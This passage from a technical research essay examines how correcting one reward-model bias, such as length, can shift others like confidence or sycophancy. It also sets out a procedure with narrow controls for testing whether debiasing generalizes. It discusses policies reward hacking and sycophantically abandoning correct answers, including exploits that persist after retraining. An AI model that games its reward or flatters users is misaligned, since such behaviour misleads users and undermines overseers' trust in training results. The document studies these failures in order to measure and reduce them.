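The evidence for that mechanism is weaker than the evidence that the penalty did harm. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, and about four fifths of the increase came from lower accuracy. The penalty may have made the policy's answers worse without lowering its confidence to match. The experimenters also did not test whether the reward model's preference for confidence drove the change, and a probability stated in a quiz is only indirectly related to the tone of the responses the reward model scored. Results also varied widely across the four seeds, with a 95% interval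 of 0.29 to 0.52 for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8.

Researchers disagree about whether length penalties must reduce the accuracy of reasoning models. *Implicit Compression Regularization* reports that larger penalties reduce accuracy more, including on held-out mathematics competitions. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, attribute the loss to poor optimization instead. With an improved training recipe and a simple limit on length, they cut response length by over 70% and exceeded the accuracy of all earlier baselines. Some of the damage in the Llama experiment may therefore come from the training recipe.

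Even so, length and confidence were coupled in this setup. A researcher who trained against length and held out confidence would have seen the confidence bias get worse. Confidence changed significantly but sycophancy did not, which agrees with the separate template tests by Fein and colleagues. This is weak evidence that the two biases are distinct, however, because the intervals on the sycophancy rates extend about six points either way. Lamparth and colleagues also note that the starting model was already sycophantic so often that the rate may have had little room to rise.

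The sycophancy result also differs from two earlier ones. Sycophantic answers to the Reddit posts were shorter, so the formula predicts that a length penalty would increase sycophancy. The penalty did not increase it here, though endorsing someone's conduct is a different behavior from abandoning a correct answer. In the experiments by Beigi and colleagues, a detector trained on length exploits greatly reduced how often the policy abandoned correct answers, but a plain length penalty did not do so here. The detector may have learned more than length, but their training had first made the policy much more sycophantic, which did not happen in the Llama runs.

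### Why a fixed test set cannot detect the change

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed audit distribution can always distinguish a removed bias from a relocated one. The result applies to ranking accuracy, win rates, linear reliance and any combination of them, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every response.

The proof constructs four cases that look identical in the audit but turn out differently in training. Each response has three features, which we can call length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality alone, the reward model adds up all three, and the correction removes length. In the audit responses the three features are independent. The cases differ only in how the features correlate among the starting policy's responses, which the audit never examines. By the formula above, the correction changes average confidence by minus the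 correlation of length with confidence, divided by β, and changes quality in the same way. With β = 1, the results are:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful correction |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Improvement with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Bias substitution |
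| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Confidence falls in the second and third rows. The definition counts any change in another spurious feature, up or down, as redirection. Changing the correlation in those rows from 0.5 to −0.5 makes confidence rise by 0.5 instead and leaves the changes in quality the same. The direction matters for a withheld test because a rise means that the correction made the withheld bias worse, while a fall may mean that the withheld bias is a relabeled variant of the corrected one and improved along with it.

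The theorem covers scores for a withheld family measured on fixed pairs of responses. Adding a sycophancy subset to a length benchmark doesn't avoid the problem, because the new subset is still a fixed set of responses.

The theorem shows that such scores can fail, but they may still be informative. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which the rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and policy results was 0.75 when the reward model selected the best of several responses, and 0.61 when a policy was trained against it. The proof also requires the audit responses to differ from the starting policy's. If they come from that policy and β is known, an auditor can weight each one by exp(score/β) to estimate what training would produce. This estimate is unreliable when the trained policy favors responses that the starting policy rarely writes.

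A companion theorem establishes what additional evidence is sufficient. The researcher trains one policy against the original reward model and another against the corrected one, then compares the two policies' averages for true quality and each listed spurious feature. If quality rises and no untargeted spurious feature changes, the correction succeeded. If quality rises but an untargeted spurious feature also changes, the success is contaminated. If quality fails to rise and an untargeted spurious feature changes, the correction substituted one bias for another. If quality falls and no untargeted spurious feature changes, it overcorrected.

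The proof takes only a few lines because these comparisons also define the outcomes. Measuring true quality is the hard part in practice. In the Llama experiment, the penalty is a harmful substitution if quality is measured by TriviaQA accuracy, but MMLU accuracy would have shown no harm.

Ranking scores also miss changes in the scale of the rewards. If a correction halves every reward, the reward model ranks all responses as before, but the policy behaves as if the drift penalty had doubled, and every feature in the formula shifts half as far. A withheld bias would then appear to fall by 50% in the policy's outputs, even though the reward model's relative preferences were unchanged. Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting the standard deviation of the rewards before and after a correction, which would reveal the change in scale.

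### Two corrections tested again

Lamparth and colleagues also re-evaluated two published corrections for length. One, by Huang and colleagues, fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it. The other is the projection by Fein and colleagues described earlier (Fein and Lamparth worked on both papers). Lamparth and colleagues used the same 64 answers per prompt as in their length correlations, and selected the answer that each of the five reward models scored highest with and without the corrections.

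On pooled AlpacaEval responses, the curve cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, the only ones a reward model chooses between, the average rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. The next table gives the within-prompt correlations and how often a judge preferred the corrected model's choice after an adjustment for length.

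| Reward model | Correlation before | After the curve | After projection | Win rate, curve | Win rate, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

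The curve reversed the sign of the length bias in all three Skywork models. For the AllenAI model, projection brought the correlation close to zero but still produced worse choices, so reducing the trained bias did not guarantee better responses. The curve's effects on win rate were all within two points of parity, and the experimenters did not tune its settings for each reward model. They also measured only length, so either overcorrection or substitution could explain the losses.

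That omission is common. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods for correcting preference-based training and found none that reported enough evidence to establish a successful correction by their standard:

- In five, quality fell in at least one setting. For two of these, the evidence comes from the re-evaluation above.
- Twelve reported better policy outputs but did not track the other spurious features. RRM and Crome are in this group.
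- Thirteen did not measure the correction's own effect on the quality of policy outputs.

None of the 30 measured confidence in policy outputs. This standard is the paper's own and is demanding, so missing it does not mean that a method failed. But claims that these methods protect against unnamed biases have not yet been checked with the test most likely to expose a side effect.

### The precedent in image classifiers

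Researchers had already seen a similar effect in image recognition, where a shortcut is a feature, such as the background, that predicts the label without being part of the object. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Zhiheng Li and colleagues found that training a classifier not to use one shortcut made it rely more on another. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of shortcuts in language models, lists measuring how shortcuts affect each other as an open problem.

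In the image case, the classifier itself learned new weights, whereas in the Llama experiment the reward model stayed fixed and only the policy changed. Once one shortcut was blocked, another became the easiest way for the classifier to predict the label. Retraining a reward model could likewise increase its weight on an untreated bias. A fixed test set can detect that increase if it includes the bias.

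Testing one feature at a time may miss a model's dependence on shortcuts. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) describes a classifier trained on small images with four artificial shortcuts, each of which matched the label 95% of the time. When one shortcut pointed to the wrong label, accuracy mostly stayed at 93% or more because the other three still pointed to the right one. The dependence became visible when two were wrong together. When the experimenters replaced the object and left all four shortcuts in place, the classifier followed the shortcuts every time. A reward model that seems unaffected by confident wording might likewise be relying on length and formatting that point the same way.

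### Withheld families in policy outputs

Suppressing a trained bias can therefore make a withheld one worse, so researchers need to measure both in the outputs of trained policies. They also need to compare each method with a correction for the trained bias alone. In the first example, removing the length reward raised the shift in confidence from 0.1 to 0.3. If a method also halves the reward model's weight on confidence, the shift is 0.15. This is 50% larger than the shift with no correction, but half the shift with a correction for length alone. The second comparison shows what the method achieved on the withheld bias.

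If the correlation is positive, a method can instead appear to generalize when it has not. In the earlier example of length and detail, removing only the length reward would also give users less detail. Policy outputs show how a correction changes behavior, but a researcher still has to test the reward model with the trained feature held fixed to find out whether its weight on the withheld feature fell.

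The four cases in the proof differ only in the starting policy, so Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing at least two starting policies from different model families. The spread in their results across seeds suggests that each policy also needs several training runs.

Even a careful test of this kind covers only the features on the researcher's list. If length, confidence and sycophancy all stay level, the policy may have shifted to a feature that isn't on the list. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment that used the same form of length penalty on other models, where the remaining problem was over-cautious refusals. The comparison also uses averages, so it would miss a policy that became more confident on hard questions and less confident on easy ones.

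*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes Dynalize, a system that identifies behaviors a policy is exploiting during training and penalizes them. In one experiment, the researchers retrained the reward model on the exploits they had found, pairing preferred responses with responses that showed the exploits. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one on the test set. A policy trained against it still exploited it, mostly in ways that were not on the first list. Exploits that emerge this way are closer to unknown biases than a family chosen in advance, though some could be old exploits under new descriptions.

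## Deciding whether a withheld family is new

Correlations, crossed edits and internal directions can each expose a relabeled variant, but any of them can miss one, so a researcher choosing a withheld family needs a procedure that combines them. Researchers in language model training, image recognition and psychological testing have faced the same problem, and each field has a test that can be applied to reward models.

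### Withholding close relatives

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) tested whether FLAN, a language model trained to follow instructions, could handle types of task it had not been trained on. They sorted 62 text datasets into 12 clusters by type of task, such as translation or sentiment analysis. Some earlier work had called a task unseen if the same dataset was absent from training. Wei and colleagues used a stricter rule, counting a dataset as unseen only if training had included nothing from any cluster it belonged to.

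Wei and colleagues also dropped clusters from training that seemed too similar to the one being tested. Natural language inference asks whether one sentence follows from another, and paraphrase detection asks whether two sentences mean the same thing. Sentences with the same meaning follow from each other, so they never trained FLAN on one of these clusters before testing it on the other. Another cluster combined reading comprehension with commonsense reasoning, so to test on it, they also removed the separate reading comprehension and commonsense reasoning clusters from training.

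The rule for combined clusters applies to many entries on the published bias lists. For example, concreteness in JudgeBiasBench combines detail with jargon, so anyone who withholds it should train on neither detail nor jargon.

Wei and colleagues trained a separate model for each cluster they tested, so the overall result did not depend on one choice of test cluster. A reward model developer could likewise withhold each bias family in turn, which would take one training run per family. In a further experiment, FLAN's performance on three withheld clusters generally rose as Wei and colleagues added training clusters, but they could not tell which training cluster had helped with which test cluster. A developer could investigate this for bias families by removing one trained family at a time. If the gain on a withheld family disappears only when length is removed from training, length was probably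 its source.

The weakness of this approach is that people decided which tasks were similar by looking at them. That is riskier for biases, because two cues that look unrelated to a person can affect a model in much the same way.

### Measuring the distance from training to test

Image recognition researchers have run the same kind of test and measured the results. Developers often make a classifier more robust by randomly altering its training images, then test it on images with other defects, such as noise or blur. They usually exclude the exact test defects from training, but Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, found that this is not enough to make those defects new to the classifier. They trained classifiers on several kinds of alteration, none of which was motion blur, and tested them on motion-blurred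 images. Geometric alterations helped considerably, while color alterations did not help at all. The training process overlaid altered copies of each image, and several slightly shifted copies look very much like a blur.

To measure such similarities, Mintun and colleagues used a classifier trained without any of the alterations under study. For each alteration t, they calculated f(t), the average change it makes in that classifier's last hidden layer. The distance from a set of training alterations A to a test defect c is then

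$$d(A, c) = \min_{a \in A} \lVert f(a) - \bar{f}(c) \rVert$$

where f̄(c) is the average over many examples of the defect. The formula uses the nearest training alteration, not the average one, because a few similar examples are enough. In one experiment, the training images had a mixture of two defects, and error on the first stayed low until almost none of the images contained it. Across 512 combinations of alterations, a smaller distance went with a lower error. The rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 defects.

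Mintun and colleagues then created 30 new defects and kept the 10 that were least like those in a standard benchmark. They set the severity so that an ordinary classifier found the new set about as hard as the old one. The table gives error rates for some of the methods they tested, and the gain of each over ordinary training. (The last method used different training settings.)

| Training method | Error, standard defects | Error, dissimilar defects | Gain, standard (points) | Gain, dissimilar (points) |
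|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every method designed around altered images did worse on the dissimilar defects. Patch Gaussian and AugMix did equally well on the standard benchmark, but on the new defects AugMix kept about 60% of its gain and Patch Gaussian only about an eighth. Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of an image, and the standard benchmark includes several kinds of noise. The new defects therefore separated a method that had generalized somewhat from one that had mostly trained on something like the test.

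A researcher could calculate the same distance for rewrites of responses. They would apply every training edit and every test edit to the same set of responses and record the average change each edit causes in the hidden states of a language model that the debiasing method has not modified. They would then find the training edit nearest to each test edit. This would compare what the edits do to the text rather than the biases' descriptions.

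No study appears to have checked whether this distance predicts transfer between reward model biases, so for now it is better for ranking candidate families than for confirming that any of them is new. It can also fail on images. It placed one kind of noise far from the benchmark, although the benchmark contained a conceptually similar kind and every altered-image method improved performance on that noise.

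### Checking that the withheld bias is one thing

Distance is useful only if the withheld bias is a single, measurable thing. Psychologists faced this problem when they developed tests for new personality traits and abilities. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring at least two traits, each by at least two methods. Two measures of the same trait should agree with each other more than with measures of a different trait.

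A classic failure to establish a new trait is the test of "social intelligence" that R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Three of its parts covered memory for names and faces, sense of humor, and recognition of mental states. The correlations between these parts averaged 0.28. Their correlations with parts of a general mental ability test averaged 0.33, even after excluding pairs that used the same kind of task. The data gave no reason to think that social intelligence was a separate ability, so the test was like a withheld family that is only a relabeled variant of an existing one.

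Campbell and Fiske also found that the method of measurement often mattered more than the trait. When schoolchildren rated their classmates, the ratings for courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Reward model benchmarks have a similar problem. JudgeBiasBench uses one language model to write all its superficial quality tests and always adds the tested feature to the worse response. A reward model that has learned to penalize that language model's style could therefore improve on several biases at once.

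A withheld family therefore needs two kinds of test. For sycophancy, one could be a fixed template in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and the other a set of rewritten responses. Suppose a researcher scores 40 reward models on both, and on two tests of length bias. If the sycophancy tests correlate at 0.6 with each other and at 0.2 with the length tests, there is some evidence of a separate sycophancy bias. Correlations of 0.3 and 0.5 would provide no such evidence. The seven reward models that Zhou and colleagues tested are far too few for this comparison, but a developer could train dozens of small ones on different samples of preference data.

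Noise can make a relabeled variant look new, because unreliable measurements weaken every correlation:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{q_1 q_2}$$

Here q₁ and q₂ are the reliabilities of the two tests, where 1 means no random error. If both are 0.5, a true correlation of 0.8 between two biases appears as 0.4. In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) identify this shrinkage and the lack of significance tests as weaknesses of the original method. They estimate each trait from several items, correct for measurement error, and test each comparison formally.

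Even with these corrections, the method can show only that a bias is distinct from the biases the researcher compared it with. As Campbell and Fiske point out, nobody can establish that a trait differs from all others.

### The narrow control

The last test applies only to debiasing. A narrow control is a simple method, such as a length penalty, that removes only the trained bias. The researcher applies the control to the same reward model, measures the withheld family, and credits the method under test only with its improvement beyond the control's.

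If a family counted as new only when training on the other families did not reduce its bias, no method could ever succeed on a new family. Any method that reduced the withheld bias would make the family not new by definition, so only failures would count as results on new families.

The control avoids this circularity because it is a different method with limits the researcher knows in advance. A length penalty is a single number and cannot learn anything general about padding or persuasion, so any effect it has on a withheld family does not require generalization. The method under test can still outperform the length penalty on that family.

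Here is an invented example. A developer trains a method against length bias and withholds a family called "excessive detail". The flip rates are:

| Reward model | Flip rate on excessive detail |
|---|---|
| No correction | 30% |
| Narrow control (length penalty) | 20% |
| Method under test | 17% |

The method improved the flip rate by 13 points, but the length penalty achieved 10 of those without any generalization, so only the other 3 are evidence that the method generalized.

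Those 3 points may also be noise. Suppose the test has 300 pairs that all three reward models judged correctly before the edit. Then 60 judgments flip under the control and 51 under the method. If 21 pairs flip only under the control and 12 only under the method, the difference of 9 has a standard error of about √33, or 5.7, and is not statistically significant. The same proportions in a test of 1,200 pairs would give a significant difference.

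Beigi and colleagues compared their detectors with ODIN, a method that separates length from quality in a reward model and comes close to a real narrow control. ODIN reduced sycophancy by 19.5 points, from 71.8% to 52.3%. In a separate experiment, the detector trained on length exploits reduced sycophancy by 30.3 points, so with ODIN as the control, only about 11 of those points would count. ODIN reduced code gaming by 19.2 points and the length detector by only 9.7, so the detector would get no credit for that reduction.

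This comparison is rough. ODIN left the policy less helpful (64.1, down from 77.4), which suggests that it weakened training in general. It also removed only about 75% of the length that training had added, while the length detector removed about 93%. A fair control should reduce the trained bias about as much as the method does, without harming quality more than the method does.

Fein and colleagues' length projection meets those conditions fairly well. When reward models chose the best of 64 answers to school mathematics problems, the projection reduced the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.076 to 0.007, and accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. Three other methods, PoE, ALBM and Length-Penalty, are also useful in a withheld test because they mainly target length. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* leaves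 them out of its sycophancy comparison for the same reason.

The control should also match the shape of the bias. Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that the relationship between length and reward flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens. If so, a constant penalty per word would be too weak for short responses or too strong for long ones, and a fitted curve would work better.

If a method retrains the reward model, the researcher needs a second control to measure the effect of retraining itself. Zhou and colleagues show how to do this, although they were testing trained biases. They trained reward models with each combination of two losses and two datasets, one with examples of bias and one without. The flip rate was 33.3% with the ordinary loss and no bias examples. Changing only the loss reduced it to 30.4%, adding only the bias examples reduced it to 14.4%, and doing both reduced it to 12.2%.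 About 3 points of the total 21-point reduction could therefore come from the new loss alone.

### The procedure

These tests fit together in the following order.

1. **List every feature that the training data changed.** This includes changes that nobody intended. To make Zhou and colleagues' training data, GPT-4o wrote the biased responses and put subtle errors in them, while the preferred responses stayed as they were. A reward model could learn from these pairs to penalize GPT-4o's style, or errors in general, along with the named biases.
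2. **State the granularity and the mechanism.** For each candidate family, write down the change that defines it and the reason that change might earn reward. "Adds a named source, which makes a claim look checked" is precise enough to test, whereas "improves presentation" is not. Two cues that earn reward for the same reason probably belong together, even if they look different.
3. **Sort the candidates into near and far families before training.** A family is near if its feature usually changes with a trained one, if it earns reward for the same reason, or if its edits are close to a training edit by the distance measure. Mintun and colleagues fixed their rule for choosing dissimilar defects before they looked at any method's results, which kept them from choosing a test to suit a method.
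4. **Remove the withheld families from training.** Delete every training example in which a withheld bias could apply. For a far family, delete examples of its close relatives too.
5. **Keep one far family for tuning and another for the final test.** A developer who repeatedly adjusts a method to do well on a family can no longer call that family withheld. Mintun and colleagues recommend the same split for image defects.
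6. **Measure each withheld bias with the trained features fixed.** Use crossed edits where possible, and at least two kinds of test.
7. **Run the narrow control.** Report the uncorrected result, the control's result and the method's result, all on the same pairs.
8. **Report near and far families separately.** Give a figure for each family as well as the averages, since one large gain can hide several losses.
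9. **Repeat the analysis under another reasonable division.** If the conclusion changes, report both versions.
10. **Measure the families again in the outputs of trained policies,** because a fixed test set cannot reveal every side effect of a correction.

Steps 6 and 7 overlap, but both are needed. A length penalty cannot change which of two responses wins if they have the same number of words, so any effect of the penalty on the withheld family means that the test pairs still differ in length. A projection can change the result even when the lengths match, if length and the withheld feature share a direction inside the reward model. Holding the trained feature constant in the text would not reveal that overlap.

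### A method trained on length and formatting

Suppose a developer trains a reward model on pairs in which a language model has lengthened the rejected response or added Markdown to it. The developer could then withhold concreteness, sycophancy, authority and position. Sycophancy needs two entries because praise and false agreement are separate behaviors.

| Candidate | Overlap with the training | Test with length and formatting fixed | Group |
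|---|---|---|---|
| Concreteness | Details usually add words | Replace "many people" with "4,200 people" | Near |
| Praise of the user | Often an extra opening sentence | Swap it for a neutral opening of equal length | Near |
| False agreement | Evidence conflicts | Compare short replies that agree and disagree | Control decides |
| Authority | Citations add words and sometimes italics | Swap a plain phrase for a named source of equal length | Far |
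| Position in a list | Almost none | Reorder the options | Far |

**Concreteness** may not be withheld. If the language model lengthened the training responses by adding facts, the reward model has already trained against added detail. If it added only filler, concreteness is still a near family, because both cues make a response look more informative. The length direction that Fein and colleagues found probably reflects detail too, so using their projection as the control could lead to some of the method's effect being attributed to the projection. A projection built from responses padded with filler would be narrower.

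**False agreement** is the hardest family to place. Whether a response agrees with the user depends on the prompt, while its length and formatting do not, which suggests a far family. But according to Lamparth and colleagues, Beigi and colleagues found that sycophancy and length exploits occupy nearly identical regions of a reward model's internal space, so false agreement should count as near for a method that works on those internal states. For other methods, the developer can run the control on replies of equal length. The family is near for that reward model if a length projection reduces the preference for false agreement, and can count as far if the projection has no effect.

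**Authority** is a far family because it relies on borrowed credibility, which neither length nor formatting provides. It seems near at first because a citation makes a response longer. Yin and colleagues also added scholarly jargon in their authority test and left the correct answers plain. Once the two versions match in length, formatting and vocabulary, only the borrowed credibility remains.

Authority bias is difficult to use in practice because some reward models have very little of it to remove. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B had an authority flip rate of 3.5% on JudgeBiasBench, or about 11 of some 311 originally correct judgments, so even a perfect method could prevent only those errors. The developer should choose a reward model with a larger authority bias, or measure changes in the scores instead of counting flips.

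A reward model that succeeds on both authority and false agreement might also have learned one general correction that covers both. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) describes training five chat models to resist pressure from authority cues, then testing them on multiple-choice questions with a suggested wrong answer, which the training did not include. Sycophancy fell by 15.9 to 16.9 percentage points in all five models, which the paper attributes to a general mechanism of social agreement. The paper compares each model with itself before this training, so the result does not show how much a narrower correction would have achieved. Pressure on a chat model is also different from an invented citation in a response. But the result is a good reason not to count authority and false agreement as two independent tests.

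**Position** here means an answer's place in a list within a single text, not the order of two responses, which cannot affect a reward model. Fein and colleagues found that when a text listed several answer options, scores depended on where the correct one appeared, deviating by 2% to 28% across positions. Reordering the options changes neither the words nor the formatting, so this is the cleanest far family on the list. It is also the least like ordinary conversation, so success on it would be limited evidence about biases in open-ended answers.

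The final check is to divide the families differently. Suppose the method's gains beyond the control are as follows (these numbers are invented):

| Withheld family | Gain beyond the control (points) |
|---|---|
| Concreteness | 1 |
| False agreement | 4 |
| Authority | 6 |
| Position in a list | −1 |

If the control had no effect on false agreement, the far families are false agreement, authority and position, and their average gain is 3 points. Another researcher might argue that citations, details and length all earn reward by making an answer look well researched. Authority would then be a near family, and the average gain for the far families would fall to 1.5 points. Both averages support the claim of some generalization, but its apparent size depends on how authority is classified. In the results from Yin and colleagues, by contrast, excluding authority turned the average gain into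 a loss.

### Two objections

Relabeled variants still matter in deployment. Users dislike unnecessary detail whatever researchers call it, so a method that reduces it by shortening responses helps them. The report on a method should therefore include the full 13-point improvement from the first example. But a developer who cares only about that improvement should also consider the length penalty, which provides 10 of the 13 points and is much simpler.

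The 3-point figure instead estimates how well the method might handle a bias that nobody has named. That depends on what proportion of future biases will resemble the trained ones. Suppose a method reduces near biases by 12 points and far ones by 2. The expected reduction is 10 points if 80% of the biases that emerge in deployment are near, but only 4 points if 20% are. Nobody knows the real proportion, and a preference for goblins would have been hard to predict from any list. Reporting near and far results separately lets readers apply their own estimate of that proportion.

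The other objection is that choosing a control also takes judgment, so the procedure only replaces one judgment with another. Almost any method looks general against a weak control, while a strong control may generalize a little and make the method's contribution look smaller than it is. Campbell and Fiske accepted a similar difficulty in psychology, where a response habit that one tester wants to exclude can be the trait that another wants to measure.

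The judgment cannot be eliminated, but running several controls shows how much it affects the result. In the first example, the flip rate was 20% with the length penalty and 17% with the method. Suppose that a length projection gives 19%, and a reward model retrained only on pairs that differ in length gives 18%. The method's gain is then 3 points over the penalty, 2 over the projection and 1 over the retrained model. The penalty is the most lenient control, and the retrained model is the strictest because it could have learned something about padding in general. If the method clearly improves on even the strictest control, the choice of control hardly matters. Here that improvement is only one point, so a critic could reasonably ask for a larger test before accepting that the method generalized.
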